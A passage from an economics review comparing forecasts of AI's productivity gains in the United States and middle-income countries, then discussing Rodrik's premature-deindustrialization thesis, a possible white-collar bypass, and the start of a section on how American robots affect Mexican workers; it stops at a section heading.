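|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Lower exposure only | 15% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.50% |
| Lower adoption only | 20% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 0.28% |
| Both lower | 15% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 0.21% |

The country's gain is a little under a third of the American gain, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. Lower adoption accounts for much more of the shortfall than lower exposure does.

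The example does not adjust the cost saving. Chaar and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how much time AI saves on a given task and found no clear difference between richer and poorer countries. But the formula measures the saving in money, which is probably smaller in poorer countries. A $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription costs about 10 percent of average annual income in lower-middle-income countries. A worker on average pay there would have to save more than a tenth of their time to cover the subscription's price, while an American would need to save well under 1 percent. Workers in exposed jobs earn more than average, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

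Better AI would raise the gain everywhere. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of consultants, data analysts and managers, replaces Acemoglu's 27 percent labor saving with a projected productivity effect of 175 percent. If output per hour rises by 175 percent, a task takes about 64 percent less time, so the labor saving in the formula becomes 64 percent. The American gain is then about 1.6 percent and the middle-income gain about 0.5 percent. The ratio between them doesn't change, but the gap in percentage points more than doubles.

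The study's own total is far higher, almost 20 percent over the decade, because it multiplies exposure, the productivity effect and labor's share of costs without adjusting for adoption. Adoption is the input on which the United States and middle-income countries differ most.

### The World Bank's version for 52 countries

The World Bank did a similar exercise for 52 countries, scaling six published estimates by each country's exposure to AI and current adoption. Expected productivity gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging market and developing economies. With Acemoglu's method, about two-thirds of the gap came from lower adoption and one-third from lower exposure, which is close to the split in the worked example.

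Forecasts for the United States don't transfer perfectly to other rich countries either. Chaar and colleagues cite OECD estimates in which Italy and Japan gain about half as much as the United States, because they adopt AI more slowly and have a different mix of industries. For countries with weaker skills and infrastructure, related OECD projections show gains as low as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year.

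Kose and Stamm, economists at the World Bank, use the productivity estimates to calculate potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. In the World Development Report's version of their scenarios, AI raises potential growth in advanced economies during the 2020s from 1.2 percent a year to between 1.3 and 3.6 percent, depending on the scenario. In emerging market and developing economies, it rises from 4.1 percent to 4.9 percent in the best scenario.

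EMDEs would therefore still grow faster than rich countries in the best case, but their growth lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. The ratio of rich-country output to EMDE output would then take about 55 years to halve, instead of about 25. The best case would also recover less than half of the growth that EMDEs have lost since the 2000s, when their potential growth was 5.9 percent.

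The figures in these scenarios are averages for the whole decade, but in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), Kose and Stamm model AI's effect as starting only in 2026. With that start date, AI would have to add 6 percentage points a year to rich countries' growth from 2026 to 2029 to raise the decade's average by 2.4 points. The scenarios are therefore more useful for comparing groups of countries than for predicting growth in this decade.

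In *Global Economic Prospects*, the World Bank also presents scenarios that give every group of countries the same productivity boost. In the most optimistic one, global productivity growth reaches about 2.7 percent a year and the 2030s become the strongest decade for growth since the 1970s. Kose and Stamm call these scenarios upper bounds. An official in a middle-income country should prefer the World Development Report's version, which at least lets the gains differ between groups.

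### Two estimates from the Bank for International Settlements

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) took different routes. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, looked for AI's effect in actual growth figures. They compared 16 industries in 56 economies, 29 of them advanced, between 2022 and 2023. If AI raises growth, they reasoned, industries where it is useful should outgrow the others, and by more in countries that are better prepared to use it. Their equation is:

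growth of industry j in country c = β × (preparedness of c × exposure of j) + γ × (j's share of c's economy in 2022) + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect controls for anything that affected a whole economy that year, and the industry effect controls for anything that affected an industry everywhere. Preparedness is the country's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. The estimate of β was about 3 and statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in preparedness increases growth by about 2 points more in an industry at the 90th percentile of exposure than in one at the 10th.

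To get national figures, Gambacorta and colleagues gave every country the same one-standard-deviation rise in preparedness, weighted each industry by its share of the economy and compared each result with that of Cambodia, which gained least. On average, advanced economies gained 0.6 percentage points more growth than Cambodia. Emerging markets gained 0.45 points more in their BIS bulletin, and about 0.4 points more in their working paper, which adds poorer countries such as Nepal to the group.

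The method can only compare industries and countries with each other, because the country effects remove anything AI did for a whole economy. So neither 0.6 nor 0.45 is a forecast of how much growth AI will add. The gap between them comes entirely from industry mix, because every country gets the same rise in preparedness and the same American exposure scores. The countries' actual scores, with a median of 0.71 in advanced economies and 0.54 in the others, do not affect the gap.

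High-income members raise the emerging-market average here too. Hong Kong's large financial sector gave it the second-largest gain, after Luxembourg's. Countries with a lot of low-skilled manufacturing gained less.

The growth effect looks too large for 2023, when most firms had barely started using generative AI. Other factors, such as the recovery from the pandemic, could have helped finance, education and information services grow faster in well-prepared countries that year. Gambacorta and colleagues controlled for differences in robot use and got nearly the same result, but they didn't test whether a country's income would explain the faster growth as well as its preparedness score.

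The second BIS estimate, summarized in the BIS bulletin, comes from Cornelli and colleagues' simulation of 23 advanced economies and 47 EMDEs. They assume that AI adds 0.5 percent a year to American total factor productivity for a decade, and that other countries gain according to their industries and preparedness. After ten years, GDP has risen by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If every country closes half of its preparedness gap with the United States, the difference falls below 1 point.

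A 2-point difference over a decade is about 0.2 points a year, small next to the 2.9-point growth lead EMDEs would have without AI, so on this estimate AI would slow their catching up only slightly. Cornelli and colleagues built the link between preparedness and gains into the simulation, so it can't test whether preparedness is the main cause of the difference, though the result for halving the gap makes it look that way.

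### Valuing the time AI already saves

In the IMF paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) start from data on AI use, so they don't need to forecast adoption. They used samples of about a million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by task and country. They multiplied the number of conversations on each task by an estimate of the hours saved, scaled up the total to cover other companies' chatbots, and valued each hour at the local wage for that occupation.

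One example is modifying existing software, which takes a person 3.54 hours alone and 0.30 hours with AI, a saving of 3.24 hours. The task accounts for about 4.3 percent of conversations. After scaling up, that is about 34 million conversations and 111 million hours saved a week. At an American programmer's wage of about $51 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

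Across 86 countries in February 2026, the time saved was worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their GDP. The share was 4.2 percent in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income ones and 0.1 percent in low-income ones.

The estimated total is very uncertain. Claude itself estimated the hours saved, and Fan and Nguyen assume that people use every saved hour as productively as a paid one. The total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on the assumed number of conversations and Claude's assumed market share. Fan and Nguyen describe it as an indicative measure of the labor cost of the saved time, not as an effect on GDP. The figure for rich countries, 4.2 percent of GDP, is more than six times the productivity gain that Acemoglu expects over a decade, and economists have seen little sign of anything that large in national statistics.

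The seven-to-one ratio between high- and middle-income countries is more reliable, but it is probably too high. Anthropic withholds a task's count for a country when very few conversations fall under it. Mainly for this reason, about 29 percent of conversations in the country data have no task listed, compared with under 3 percent in the global data. Countries with few users lose more of their conversations this way, so their share of the total is too low.

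Fan and Nguyen also apply one global market share to every country, which exaggerates the gap further if people in poorer countries rely more on other chatbots than people in rich countries do. However, the data leave out companies that build Claude into their own software. Those companies may be mostly in rich countries, so omitting them could make the gap look smaller than it is.

Fan and Nguyen also measure who benefits within each country. Their index is zero when AI saves time in proportion to employment and approaches 1 when nearly all the saving goes to the best-paid occupations. It is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya and 0.84 in India. Withheld data exaggerate this concentration too, since only the most common tasks are reported when a sample is small. In 20 of the 81 countries they could follow over time, every classified conversation belonged to a single occupational group.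 Still, India is a large market for Claude, so its high score probably reflects real concentration. In middle-income countries, the 0.6 percent gain goes mostly to a small group of professionals.

### Does preparedness measure anything beyond income?

Many of these forecasts use the AI Preparedness Index, which IMF economists built for 174 countries from 2023 data on roughly 30 indicators. The index gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

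Richer countries generally score higher on all of this, so the index could simply be measuring income. Fan and Nguyen's regressions are the best available test. When they use only income per person as a predictor, the value of saved time is a significantly larger share of GDP in richer countries. When they add the index's regulation score, internet use, the size of the service sector and other factors, the effect of income disappears and regulation is strongly significant. That suggests at least one part of the index contains information that income doesn't.

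However, they had to leave out the index's other three parts, which follow income too closely for their effects to be separated from it. So nobody has shown in these data that better digital infrastructure or skills raise AI use in countries at the same income. The regulation score may also partly reflect how well a country is governed in general. The BIS regression has a similar limit. When Gambacorta and colleagues entered the four parts one at a time, each gave a β of between 2.5 and 3.1, as one would expect if all four measured much the same thing.

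Countries that depart from the pattern also raise doubts. The Philippines ranks 15th and India 17th for preparedness among the 21 emerging markets in the BIS bulletin's chart. Yet Chaar and colleagues point out that both use AI more, relative to GDP, than the rich countries they looked at. They suggest this is because both specialize in exporting IT and business services, a specialization the index does not directly measure. Dividing AI use by GDP favors populous countries with low incomes, so the comparison overstates how far ahead the two are.

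The index is least accurate for the poorest countries. Chaar and colleagues note that the IMF's preparedness-based forecast gives low-income countries about half the productivity gain of advanced ones, while ChatGPT use there is a tenth as high. A country where many people lack electricity or can't read may get almost none of the benefit, whatever its other scores. The problem is smaller in middle-income countries, but 32 percent of people in the lower-middle-income group have no formal schooling, and hardly any chatbot users lack schooling.

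These doubts weaken the BIS result that closing half the preparedness gap would more than halve the growth gap. That result holds only if a government can raise its score without first becoming richer, and if a higher score leads to more AI use. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It uses another IMF model, which combines exposure, preparedness and access to data and technology, and finds that improving preparedness and access narrows the gap between advanced and low-income countries, but that much of the gap is likely to remain.

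### What if adoption doesn't stay where it is?

The World Bank's 52-country calculation holds AI adoption at its current level. That is a strong assumption for such a new technology, and the World Development Report drops it in a set of scenarios for 2035.

Some of the scenarios raise exposure to AI. If AI gradually extends to new occupations, the share of exposed jobs in low- and middle-income countries rises from about one-sixth to 25 percent by 2035. If these countries also shift toward the mix of jobs found in rich countries, fast enough to close the gap in 40 years, the share reaches just over 30 percent. If AI becomes able to do routine physical work, the share passes 50 percent, because many people in poorer countries work in factories and on farms.

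Other scenarios vary adoption, which the World Bank measures as the share of people who use ChatGPT. Adoption in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold in a decade if AI spreads as the internet did, and almost twentyfold if these countries are on course to match rich countries by 2055. The World Bank concludes that the speed of adoption will matter more than technical progress.

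The direction is right, but the comparison depends heavily on how few people in these countries currently use ChatGPT. The share of people who use a chatbot is also a poor substitute for the share of exposed tasks where firms find AI worth paying for, which the growth formula requires.

The World Bank stresses that in its most likely scenario the adoption gap between rich and poorer countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. But adoption in poorer countries grows faster in relative terms, rising tenfold, while adoption in rich countries can at most roughly quadruple because it must already be at least 24 percent. Since the task-share formula multiplies by adoption, a middle-income country's forecast would become a larger fraction of the American one even as the gap in points grew. A forecast that holds adoption at today's level therefore probably understates what middle-income countries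 will gain relative to the United States by 2035.

Firms in middle-income countries are more hopeful than the economists. In the World Bank's survey, American firms expect AI to raise productivity by about 7 percent in three years, and firms in the six other countries expect 11 percent. If AI develops quickly, they expect 8 and 21 percent. Firms that start further behind may have more to gain, but expectations are weak evidence. The survey also covers only formal firms with at least five workers, which leaves out much of the workforce in India and Nigeria.

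The World Bank's model of Poland shows how an economist could replace borrowed assumptions with a country's own. It is a computable general equilibrium model that solves for prices, wages and output in all industries at once, so workers and capital can move as AI changes costs. The task-share formula leaves out this movement. In the Poland model, firms combine "hardware" (physical labor and machines) with "software" (mental labor and AI), and AI can replace or assist mental labor at different rates in each occupation.

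In the simulations for Poland, AI raises GDP above its normal path, mostly through higher productivity. If the country adopts AI late, it never recovers the gains it missed. Finance, IT and professional services grow as a share of the economy, while the shares of manufacturing and retail stay the same. The size of the job losses depends on how easily workers move into new tasks. Poland is a high-income country, and such moves are probably harder in Mexico or India, where displaced office workers more often end up in informal jobs.

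### Models in which poorer countries lose ground

Every estimate so far shows at least a small gain for emerging economies, but some theorists argue that AI could make these economies worse off, either temporarily or permanently.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models an advanced and a developing economy in which robots, its term for AI and automation, can replace workers. Wages are higher in the advanced economy, so firms there already use more robots and gain more when robots improve. Cheaper robots also make other capital, such as buildings and conventional machines, more profitable, especially in the advanced economy. If investors can move money across borders, they move it from the developing economy to the advanced one. The developing economy's GDP then falls for a while, even though technology has improved everywhere. The wage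 gap also widens, since the advanced economy's workers have more capital to work with.

In an extended version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make become cheaper relative to everything else, so a country that exports them earns less for the same work, and its GDP can fall permanently.

Korinek and Stiglitz made a broader version of this argument in 2021. They warned that technologies that save labor and natural resources could undo much of what developing countries had gained from joining the world economy, because many of these countries sell cheap labor and resources. They also expected a few dominant firms, mostly in rich countries, to collect much of the profit.

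A newer IMF model supports the part about capital. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that Asia's advanced economies adopt AI first and grow faster immediately, while emerging ones adopt it later and pay more for capital in the meantime, which slows their growth. They expect the divergence to be temporary but possibly long. Reforms that raise productivity and skills lead to earlier adoption and larger gains. Within each country, skilled workers and older people who own assets gain most.

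The argument about capital holds only if investors can move money freely and returns are clearly higher in rich countries. Rich countries attract most foreign investment in data centers, but Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia are among the ten largest recipients, according to the World Bank. This investment creates few permanent jobs and does little for countries that receive none of it.

Trade can also work in poorer countries' favor. In *AI meets trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) simulate AI's effects through global supply chains and find that countries that are slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports of the services AI improves. They also estimate the benefit of know-how spreading from early adopters to later ones. But a country that wants to stay competitive in exposed industries has to adopt AI itself, so the finding about imports is more reassuring for a country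 that buys office services than for one that sells them, such as the Philippines.

Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that countries below a certain level of human capital struggle to catch up because too few people can learn and adapt new technology. AI would help these countries if it made learning and adopting technology easier, but it could leave them further behind if it mainly helps people and firms that are already capable. Claude use in India and Kenya is concentrated among professionals, which fits the second possibility better, although that could change as AI spreads to other work.

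The risk of a permanent loss depends most on which workers AI replaces. Today's generative AI mainly affects office work, which middle-income countries have less of, so for now the extended model of Alonso and colleagues fits industrial robots better than chatbots. That would change in the World Bank's scenario where AI learns routine physical work. Exposure in poorer countries would then more than triple, which raises their gain in the task-share formula. But AI would also replace the factory and farm workers whose low wages make these countries' exports competitive, and the formula omits that loss.

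## Premature deindustrialization in Latin America and Asia

In one of the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, poorer countries shift toward rich countries' mix of jobs fast enough to close the gap in 40 years. Governments have long had similar expectations about factory work. India, for example, aimed to create 100 million manufacturing jobs by 2022. According to *The manufacturing conundrum*, by Felipe, Mehta and Rhee, officials usually justify such targets by pointing to South Korea and Taiwan.

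In most of Latin America, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at a lower level than in the early industrializers, and when people were still much poorer. *Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2016) documents this pattern and gives the most influential explanation for it.

### Why factory jobs rise and then fall

People in a poor country spend much of their income on food, and many of them farm. As they earn more, they buy more clothes, furniture and appliances, and workers move into factories to make them. As incomes rise further, people spend more of each extra dollar on services such as health care and restaurants.

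Factories raise output per worker faster than most other businesses. Their goods get cheaper, but sales don't grow enough to keep all the workers employed, so manufacturing's share of jobs falls long before its share of output does. Rodrik estimates that in a typical country the job share peaks at nearly 20 percent, when income per person is around $6,000 in 1990 dollars. The output share, measured at constant prices, would peak only above $70,000, more than any country in the data earned. In the United States, manufacturing fell from about a quarter of jobs in the 1950s to less than a tenth, while its share of real GDP stayed the same.

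Economists care about factory jobs in poor countries for three reasons. Factories can employ many people with little schooling, which mines and banks cannot. They can sell abroad, so poor customers at home don't limit their growth. And output per worker in formal manufacturing tends to grow faster the further a country is behind the world's leaders, even where institutions and policies are weak. Rodrik calls this unconditional convergence and finds it in manufacturing but not in the rest of the economy.

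Nearly all the countries that grew by at least 4.5 percent a year for three decades industrialized rapidly, among them Spain, South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia. The exceptions were a few small countries rich in natural resources, such as Botswana and Oman.

The economist Alwyn Young has questioned part of this argument. He suggests that factories may look productive because they hire the most capable workers. If so, hiring everyone else would add much less. Rodrik accepts that this may happen, but doubts it can explain why the industries furthest behind improve fastest.

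### How far the peak moved

Rodrik uses data on 42 countries from the late 1940s to the early 2010s. He fits this equation to them:

manufacturing share = β₀ + β₁ ln(population) + β₂ ln(population)² + β₃ ln(income) + β₄ ln(income)² + country effect + period effect + error

Income is GDP per person. The squared term lets the share rise with income and then fall. The country effect accounts for lasting differences such as geography. Rodrik is interested in the period effects, which measure how far manufacturing's share in a later decade falls short of what a country with the same income and population would have had in the 1950s. For the average country after 2000, the shortfall was 11.7 percentage points in manufacturing's share of employment and 3.5 points in its share of real output.

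He then lets the curve differ before and after 1990. Before 1990, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at 21.5 percent, at an income of about $11,000. After 1990, it peaked at 18.9 percent, at about $4,300. The peak was only a little lower, but it came at about 40 percent of the earlier income. The estimated peak for output also moved to a much lower income, from about $47,000 to $20,500, but those estimates are so imprecise that their margins of error overlap. The evidence for premature deindustrialization is therefore much stronger for jobs than for output.

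### Latin America and Asia compared

Running the regression separately for each region gives very different period effects:

| Change since the 1950s not explained by income or population (percentage points) | Latin America | Asia | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs, 1980s | −7.9 | +2.2 | −5.2 |
| Share of jobs, after 2000 | −13.1 | +0.4 | −9.6 |
| Share of real output, after 2000 | −10.1 | +4.4 | +2.1 |

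The changes in Asia's job share and in the advanced economies' output share are too small to distinguish from zero. So the advanced economies lost factory jobs but kept about as much output as their incomes would predict, Asia kept its jobs and gained output, and Latin America lost both jobs and output.

South Korea's job share peaked in 1989, only three years after Brazil's and nine after Mexico's. Asia's advantage was therefore not simply that its factories kept hiring for longer. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021), in *A manufacturing renaissance*, provide newer figures for 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, which show what happened after those peaks:

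| Manufacturing's share (%) | Jobs, 1990 | Jobs, 2018 | Real output, 1990 | Real output, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Asia (including South Korea) | 26.1 | 13.9 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| Developing Asia (including China) | 10.0 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Latin America (including Brazil and Mexico) | 14.1 | 10.3 | 18.7 | 15.4 |

These are simple averages, so Hong Kong counts as much as Japan and Laos as much as China. Even so, advanced Asia started with almost twice Latin America's share of workers in factories. It then lost nearly half of that share while producing slightly more, as the United States had done. In Latin America, both the share of workers in factories and output fell.

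Manufacturing's share of jobs in China fell in the late 1990s, when the government cut back state-owned companies, and rose quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization. It has been about 20 percent since 2007. In UN data that Rodrik uses, manufacturing grew from 9 percent of China's real GDP in 1970 to 36 percent in 2013, though he had to extrapolate the earlier figures. In Latin America, it fell from 20 to 16 percent of real GDP over the same years. Mexico has regained some factory jobs since 2009, but in 2018 their share of employment was still lower than in the early 1990s.

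### Did trade or technology cause it?

Rodrik's explanation uses a model with two sectors, manufacturing and everything else. In a country that trades little, faster productivity growth in manufacturing lowers the domestic price of manufactured goods. If demand responds only weakly to the lower price, manufacturing loses workers while its share of real output rises. This describes the rich countries fairly well.

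A small country open to trade cannot affect world prices, and it can export whatever its own people don't buy. In that case, manufacturing's share of jobs rises or falls with the sign of:

p̂ₘ + θ̂ₘ − θ̂ₙ

Here p̂ₘ is growth in the world price of manufactured goods relative to everything else, and θ̂ₘ and θ̂ₙ are productivity growth in manufacturing and in the rest of the economy. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in a country's factories and by 1 percent elsewhere. Manufacturing gains workers as long as its relative price falls by less than 2 percent a year. If the price falls by 3 percent, manufacturing shrinks even though its productivity is growing faster than in the rest of the economy.

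In this model, efficiency gains in Brazil's own factories would have created factory jobs, so the job losses must have come from falling world prices or from trade liberalization that exposed Brazilian firms to those prices. Rodrik says such countries "imported" deindustrialization from abroad.

The output figures support Rodrik's trade explanation. In the 26 countries where manufactured goods make up less than three-quarters of exports, manufacturing's share of real output after 2000 was 12.3 points lower than income and population would predict. In the other 16, it was about as predicted. *Premature Deindustrialisation in the Developing World* (Rodrik, 2017) also reports that countries with smaller manufacturing sectors moved further away from manufacturing, which also points to trade.

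Trade liberalization explains the timing less well. Most Latin American governments opened their economies in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but much of the deindustrialization had happened by then. In the 1980s, the shortfall in manufacturing jobs was already 60 percent of its eventual size, and the output shortfall was about half. Manufacturing's share of jobs had peaked in 1954 in Chile and in 1958 in Argentina.

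Prices are also a problem for the theory. The relative price of manufactured goods stayed roughly flat in Mexico, and Rodrik notes that prices moved against manufacturing less in Latin America than in other regions. Under his formula, even a small fall in price would cost jobs if productivity in the region's factories grew no faster than in its other businesses. Commodity booms would also cost factory jobs, since they raise what mines and farms can earn relative to factories. But in both cases the cause lies partly inside Latin America and not only in cheap imports.

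Labor-saving technology explains the fall in manufacturing's share of jobs better than the fall in its share of output. When Rodrik repeats the regression with data on 87 countries, manufacturing's share of jobs fell about as much in exporters of manufactured goods as in other countries, by 6.9 percentage points against 6.6 since the 1970s. In 40 mostly European countries, nearly all the decline in manufacturing's share of jobs between 1995 and 2009 was among low-skilled workers. Machines or imports from countries with cheaper labor could have caused this.

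The effects of technology and trade are hard to separate, because better machines abroad are one reason world prices fell. Most plausibly, technology reduced the number of workers factories needed almost everywhere, while trade determined which countries kept the factories. Trade explains Latin America's lost output after 1990 better than technology does, but it is a weaker explanation for the jobs the region lost before then.

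### Has manufacturing come back?

Felipe, Mehta and Rhee (2019), in *Manufacturing matters…but it's the jobs that count*, broadly agree with Rodrik. They find that every rich economy today, apart from oil producers, once had at least 18 percent of its workers in manufacturing. Countries now usually peak below that level, whereas earlier industrializers often passed 30 percent. Manufacturing's share of output has held up better but is a poor predictor of prosperity. In their earlier work, a country's peak output share did not significantly improve the prediction after they accounted for its peak job share and the year manufacturing peaked.

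The 18 percent threshold is based on countries that are already rich, so it does not show whether a country could become rich some other way. Whether a country meets it also depends on the data used. In *The manufacturing conundrum*, Felipe and colleagues put industry's share of jobs in China below 16 percent and expected little further rise. Kruse and colleagues report 20 percent, which puts China above the threshold.

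Felipe and colleagues attribute premature deindustrialization mostly to the growing manufacturing capabilities of a few very populous countries. The UN figures fit this explanation, since manufacturing moved between countries without shrinking as a share of the world economy. It made up 17 percent of the world's real GDP in 1970 and 18 percent in 2013, while China's share of world manufacturing output rose from almost nothing to 18 percent. The cause matters for the countries that lost factories, because factories that moved to China may move again as Chinese wages rise, but jobs that machines have taken are unlikely to return.

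In a 2018 IMF chapter, Chen, Gruss and colleagues report that manufacturing's share of employment has been fairly stable in developing economies, while it has fallen for nearly five decades in advanced ones. This is compatible with Rodrik's thesis because he measures how far countries fall behind the path that earlier industrializers took. A country whose income doubles while its manufacturing share stays flat has fallen behind that path, even though its share has not declined.

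Kruse and colleagues offer a more serious challenge. Using nearly the same regression on their newer data, they find that deindustrialization was widespread until the early 2000s and then reversed in many places. After allowing for income and population, manufacturing's share of jobs was 1 percentage point higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s in developing Asia, and 1.9 points higher in sub-Saharan Africa excluding Mauritius. In the journal version, *A manufacturing (re)naissance*, they describe a renaissance in several middle-income countries and industrialization in many low-income ones.

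These results depend on which countries are in the sample. When Kruse and colleagues include only the countries in Rodrik's data, the gains in developing Asia and Africa are no longer statistically significant. Cambodia and Viet Nam, which Rodrik's data lacked, appear to account for much of the Asian result. Thailand and Indonesia also gained factory jobs relative to their incomes, while the Philippines lost them. Latin America as a whole kept losing them, although Bolivia was an exception.

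Most of the growth in African manufacturing jobs was in small, unregistered firms, and manufacturing productivity there grew by only 0.1 percent a year in the 2010s. These jobs absorb workers but don't bring the productivity catch-up that made manufacturing special.

The claim that poorer countries cannot count on repeating the rich countries' path has held up, most clearly in Latin America. But the claim that they can no longer industrialize is too strong. By 2018, the share of workers in factory jobs in Viet Nam had nearly reached China's.

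### Growth through services

Latin Americans who didn't find factory jobs mostly went into services, often informal ones, and Rodrik reports that economy-wide productivity suffered. In 2016 he doubted that services could replace manufacturing as a way to catch up with rich countries. IT and finance are productive and can be exported, but they hire mainly educated people. Less educated workers can find jobs in shops, restaurants and repair work, but productivity in these services grows slowly or they can sell only to local customers, whose incomes limit their growth. Better schools and institutions could support growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year, as in the advanced economies, but that is too slow for a poorer country to catch up.

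In 2024, Rodrik and Stiglitz proposed a strategy based partly on services. They argue that export factories will employ too few people, so governments should invest in the green transition and help raise productivity in the services that employ most less-educated workers. The strategy is more a response to the lack of alternatives than a proven model. Except in a few resource-rich economies, sustained rapid catch-up has historically required industrialization.

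AI could help with one of Rodrik's two objections. Local services might improve faster than they used to if a shopkeeper can use AI on a phone to manage stock or a health worker can use it to check a diagnosis. Demand would still be limited, however. If a shop assistant serves customers twice as fast but the town has the same number of customers, the shop may need fewer assistants. The proposal therefore works best if productivity rises in many services at once, so that people also have more money to spend.

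### The white-collar bypass

Gmyrek and colleagues worry about a white-collar bypass, in which AI takes over clerical jobs before poorer countries have created many of them. This would repeat in office work what Latin America experienced in manufacturing.

The comparison works best for office services that companies sell abroad. If AI lowers the world price of answering a customer's call, a firm in Manila has to match that price whether or not it uses AI itself. This is Rodrik's small open economy, with p̂ₘ standing for the price of a call. A country can therefore lose office jobs in these services because world prices fall, as Brazil lost factory jobs.

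The comparison with deindustrialization is much weaker for most office workers, because they serve local employers. Chinese shirt imports can eliminate a Brazilian textile worker's job without any Brazilian company buying a machine, but a receptionist at a São Paulo clinic loses her job to AI only if the clinic installs it. Firms in middle-income countries are slower to use AI for advanced purposes, and lower wages give them less reason to replace people. Job losses could therefore come later than in rich countries, and some jobs may appear in the meantime.

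For this local work, Rodrik's other case applies, and the effect on jobs depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. Many small businesses in India or Mexico have never paid for proper bookkeeping. If AI makes it cheap enough, accountants who use AI could gain clients, and the number of accountants could grow. Nobody has good estimates of this demand response for middle-income countries, and it may differ a lot between services such as bookkeeping and data entry.

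Office work has also never played the role in poor countries that manufacturing played in South Korea. It mostly requires at least secondary schooling, so it was not the usual way out of farming for people with less education. Economists have not shown that its productivity converges unconditionally either. Losing office jobs would hurt educated young people and women most and could shrink an already small middle class, but it would not close the main route out of rural poverty the way Rodrik fears premature deindustrialization has.

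Cheaper office services would also benefit the countries that buy them. Rodrik similarly argues that net importers of factory goods gain from falling prices, and that cheaper machinery can encourage investment. A small Thai exporter that couldn't afford a translator or a lawyer may now get some of that help from a chatbot. Whether the gain makes up for the missing jobs depends on who receives it, because savings that go to company owners do little for graduates who can't find work.

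There is also less evidence for AI, because Rodrik had about six decades of employment data, while AI exposure scores cover only today's jobs. A direct test would be to estimate Rodrik's equation with the clerical share of employment in place of the manufacturing share, and check for negative period effects in middle-income countries. Too few years have passed since 2022 for such a test to show much.

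If the bypass does happen, the task-share calculation will not capture it. A country that never develops many office jobs will have fewer exposed tasks, so the calculation will predict a smaller gain from AI. Exposure counts will also show fewer jobs at risk, making the country look safer from automation because the jobs never appeared. The World Bank's scenario in which exposure passes 30 percent by 2035 has the opposite problem, because it assumes that poorer countries will keep adding the kinds of jobs that rich countries have.

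## Robots in the United States and workers in Mexico, Colombia and Brazil

The task-share calculation assumes that a technology changes a country's economy only if firms there adopt it. Industrial robots are a good test of that assumption because American factories installed about 234,000 of them between 1993 and 2015, many in industries that also buy parts from Mexico or assemble goods there. Rodrik argued that Latin America lost factory jobs partly because of prices set abroad, and robots are one reason those prices fell.

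### Two opposing effects

Suppose a carmaker in Detroit installs robots to build engines. Brookings' *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua?* uses this example to point out that, after decades of offshoring, some of the workers the robots replace live in northern Mexico. If the carmaker stops buying engine parts from Chihuahua, it is reshoring, or moving production back from a lower-wage country. If it only cancels plans to expand in Mexico, the loss to Mexican workers is similar, even though no production has moved.

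Robots also make cars cheaper, which can increase demand for Mexican workers. The carmaker sells more cars and needs more of the parts that people still assemble by hand, such as seats and wiring, which Mexican factories can supply. The net effect on Mexico depends largely on whether the robots do the same tasks as Mexican workers.

American firms have reason to put their robots in the United States, where specialists to install and maintain them are easier to find. This work costs another 40 to 150 percent of a robot's price. Producing at home also saves on transport.

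Automated production doesn't always stay in rich countries, though. Adidas built two largely robotic shoe factories, in Germany and Atlanta, that together employed about 160 workers, compared with over 1,000 at a typical factory in Asia. In 2019 the company announced it would close both and use their technology at suppliers in Asia.

### How economists measure exposure to foreign robots

Researchers estimate how American robots affect Mexican workers by comparing local areas within Mexico, because no records link individual job losses there to particular robots in the United States. An area is exposed if its export industries are ones in which American factories have added many robots. If those robots reduce employment in Mexico, employment should grow more slowly in exposed areas than in others.

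The most detailed study of jobs is by Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, who uses census data for 1,805 Mexican local labor markets from 1990 to 2015. His measure of an area's exposure is:

exposure = sum over industries of (export plants' share of local jobs) × (new American robots × reliance on Mexico) ÷ (Mexico's export-plant jobs)

An industry's reliance on Mexico is American imports from Mexico as a share of American output in that industry. The job figures are from 1990, before robots spread, and cover maquiladoras, factories that import parts tariff-free, assemble them and export the product.

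In an invented example, American carmakers add 50,000 robots, and imports from Mexico equal 4 percent of their output. The formula treats 4 percent of the robots, or 2,000, as competing with Mexican workers. If Mexico has 100,000 workers in car-industry export plants, that is 20 robots per thousand of those workers. A town with 5 percent of its jobs in those plants has an exposure of 5 percent of 20, or one robot per thousand workers.

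A simple comparison could still mislead, because trouble hiring at Mexican factories might cause American carmakers to buy robots. Faber therefore uses an instrument, a stand-in that is related to American robot use but should not respond to conditions in Mexico. He replaces American robot use with robot installations in the same industries in nine European countries, which buy little from Mexico. He also replaces reliance on Mexico with a measure of how much each American industry buys from abroad in general.

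### Two studies of Mexico

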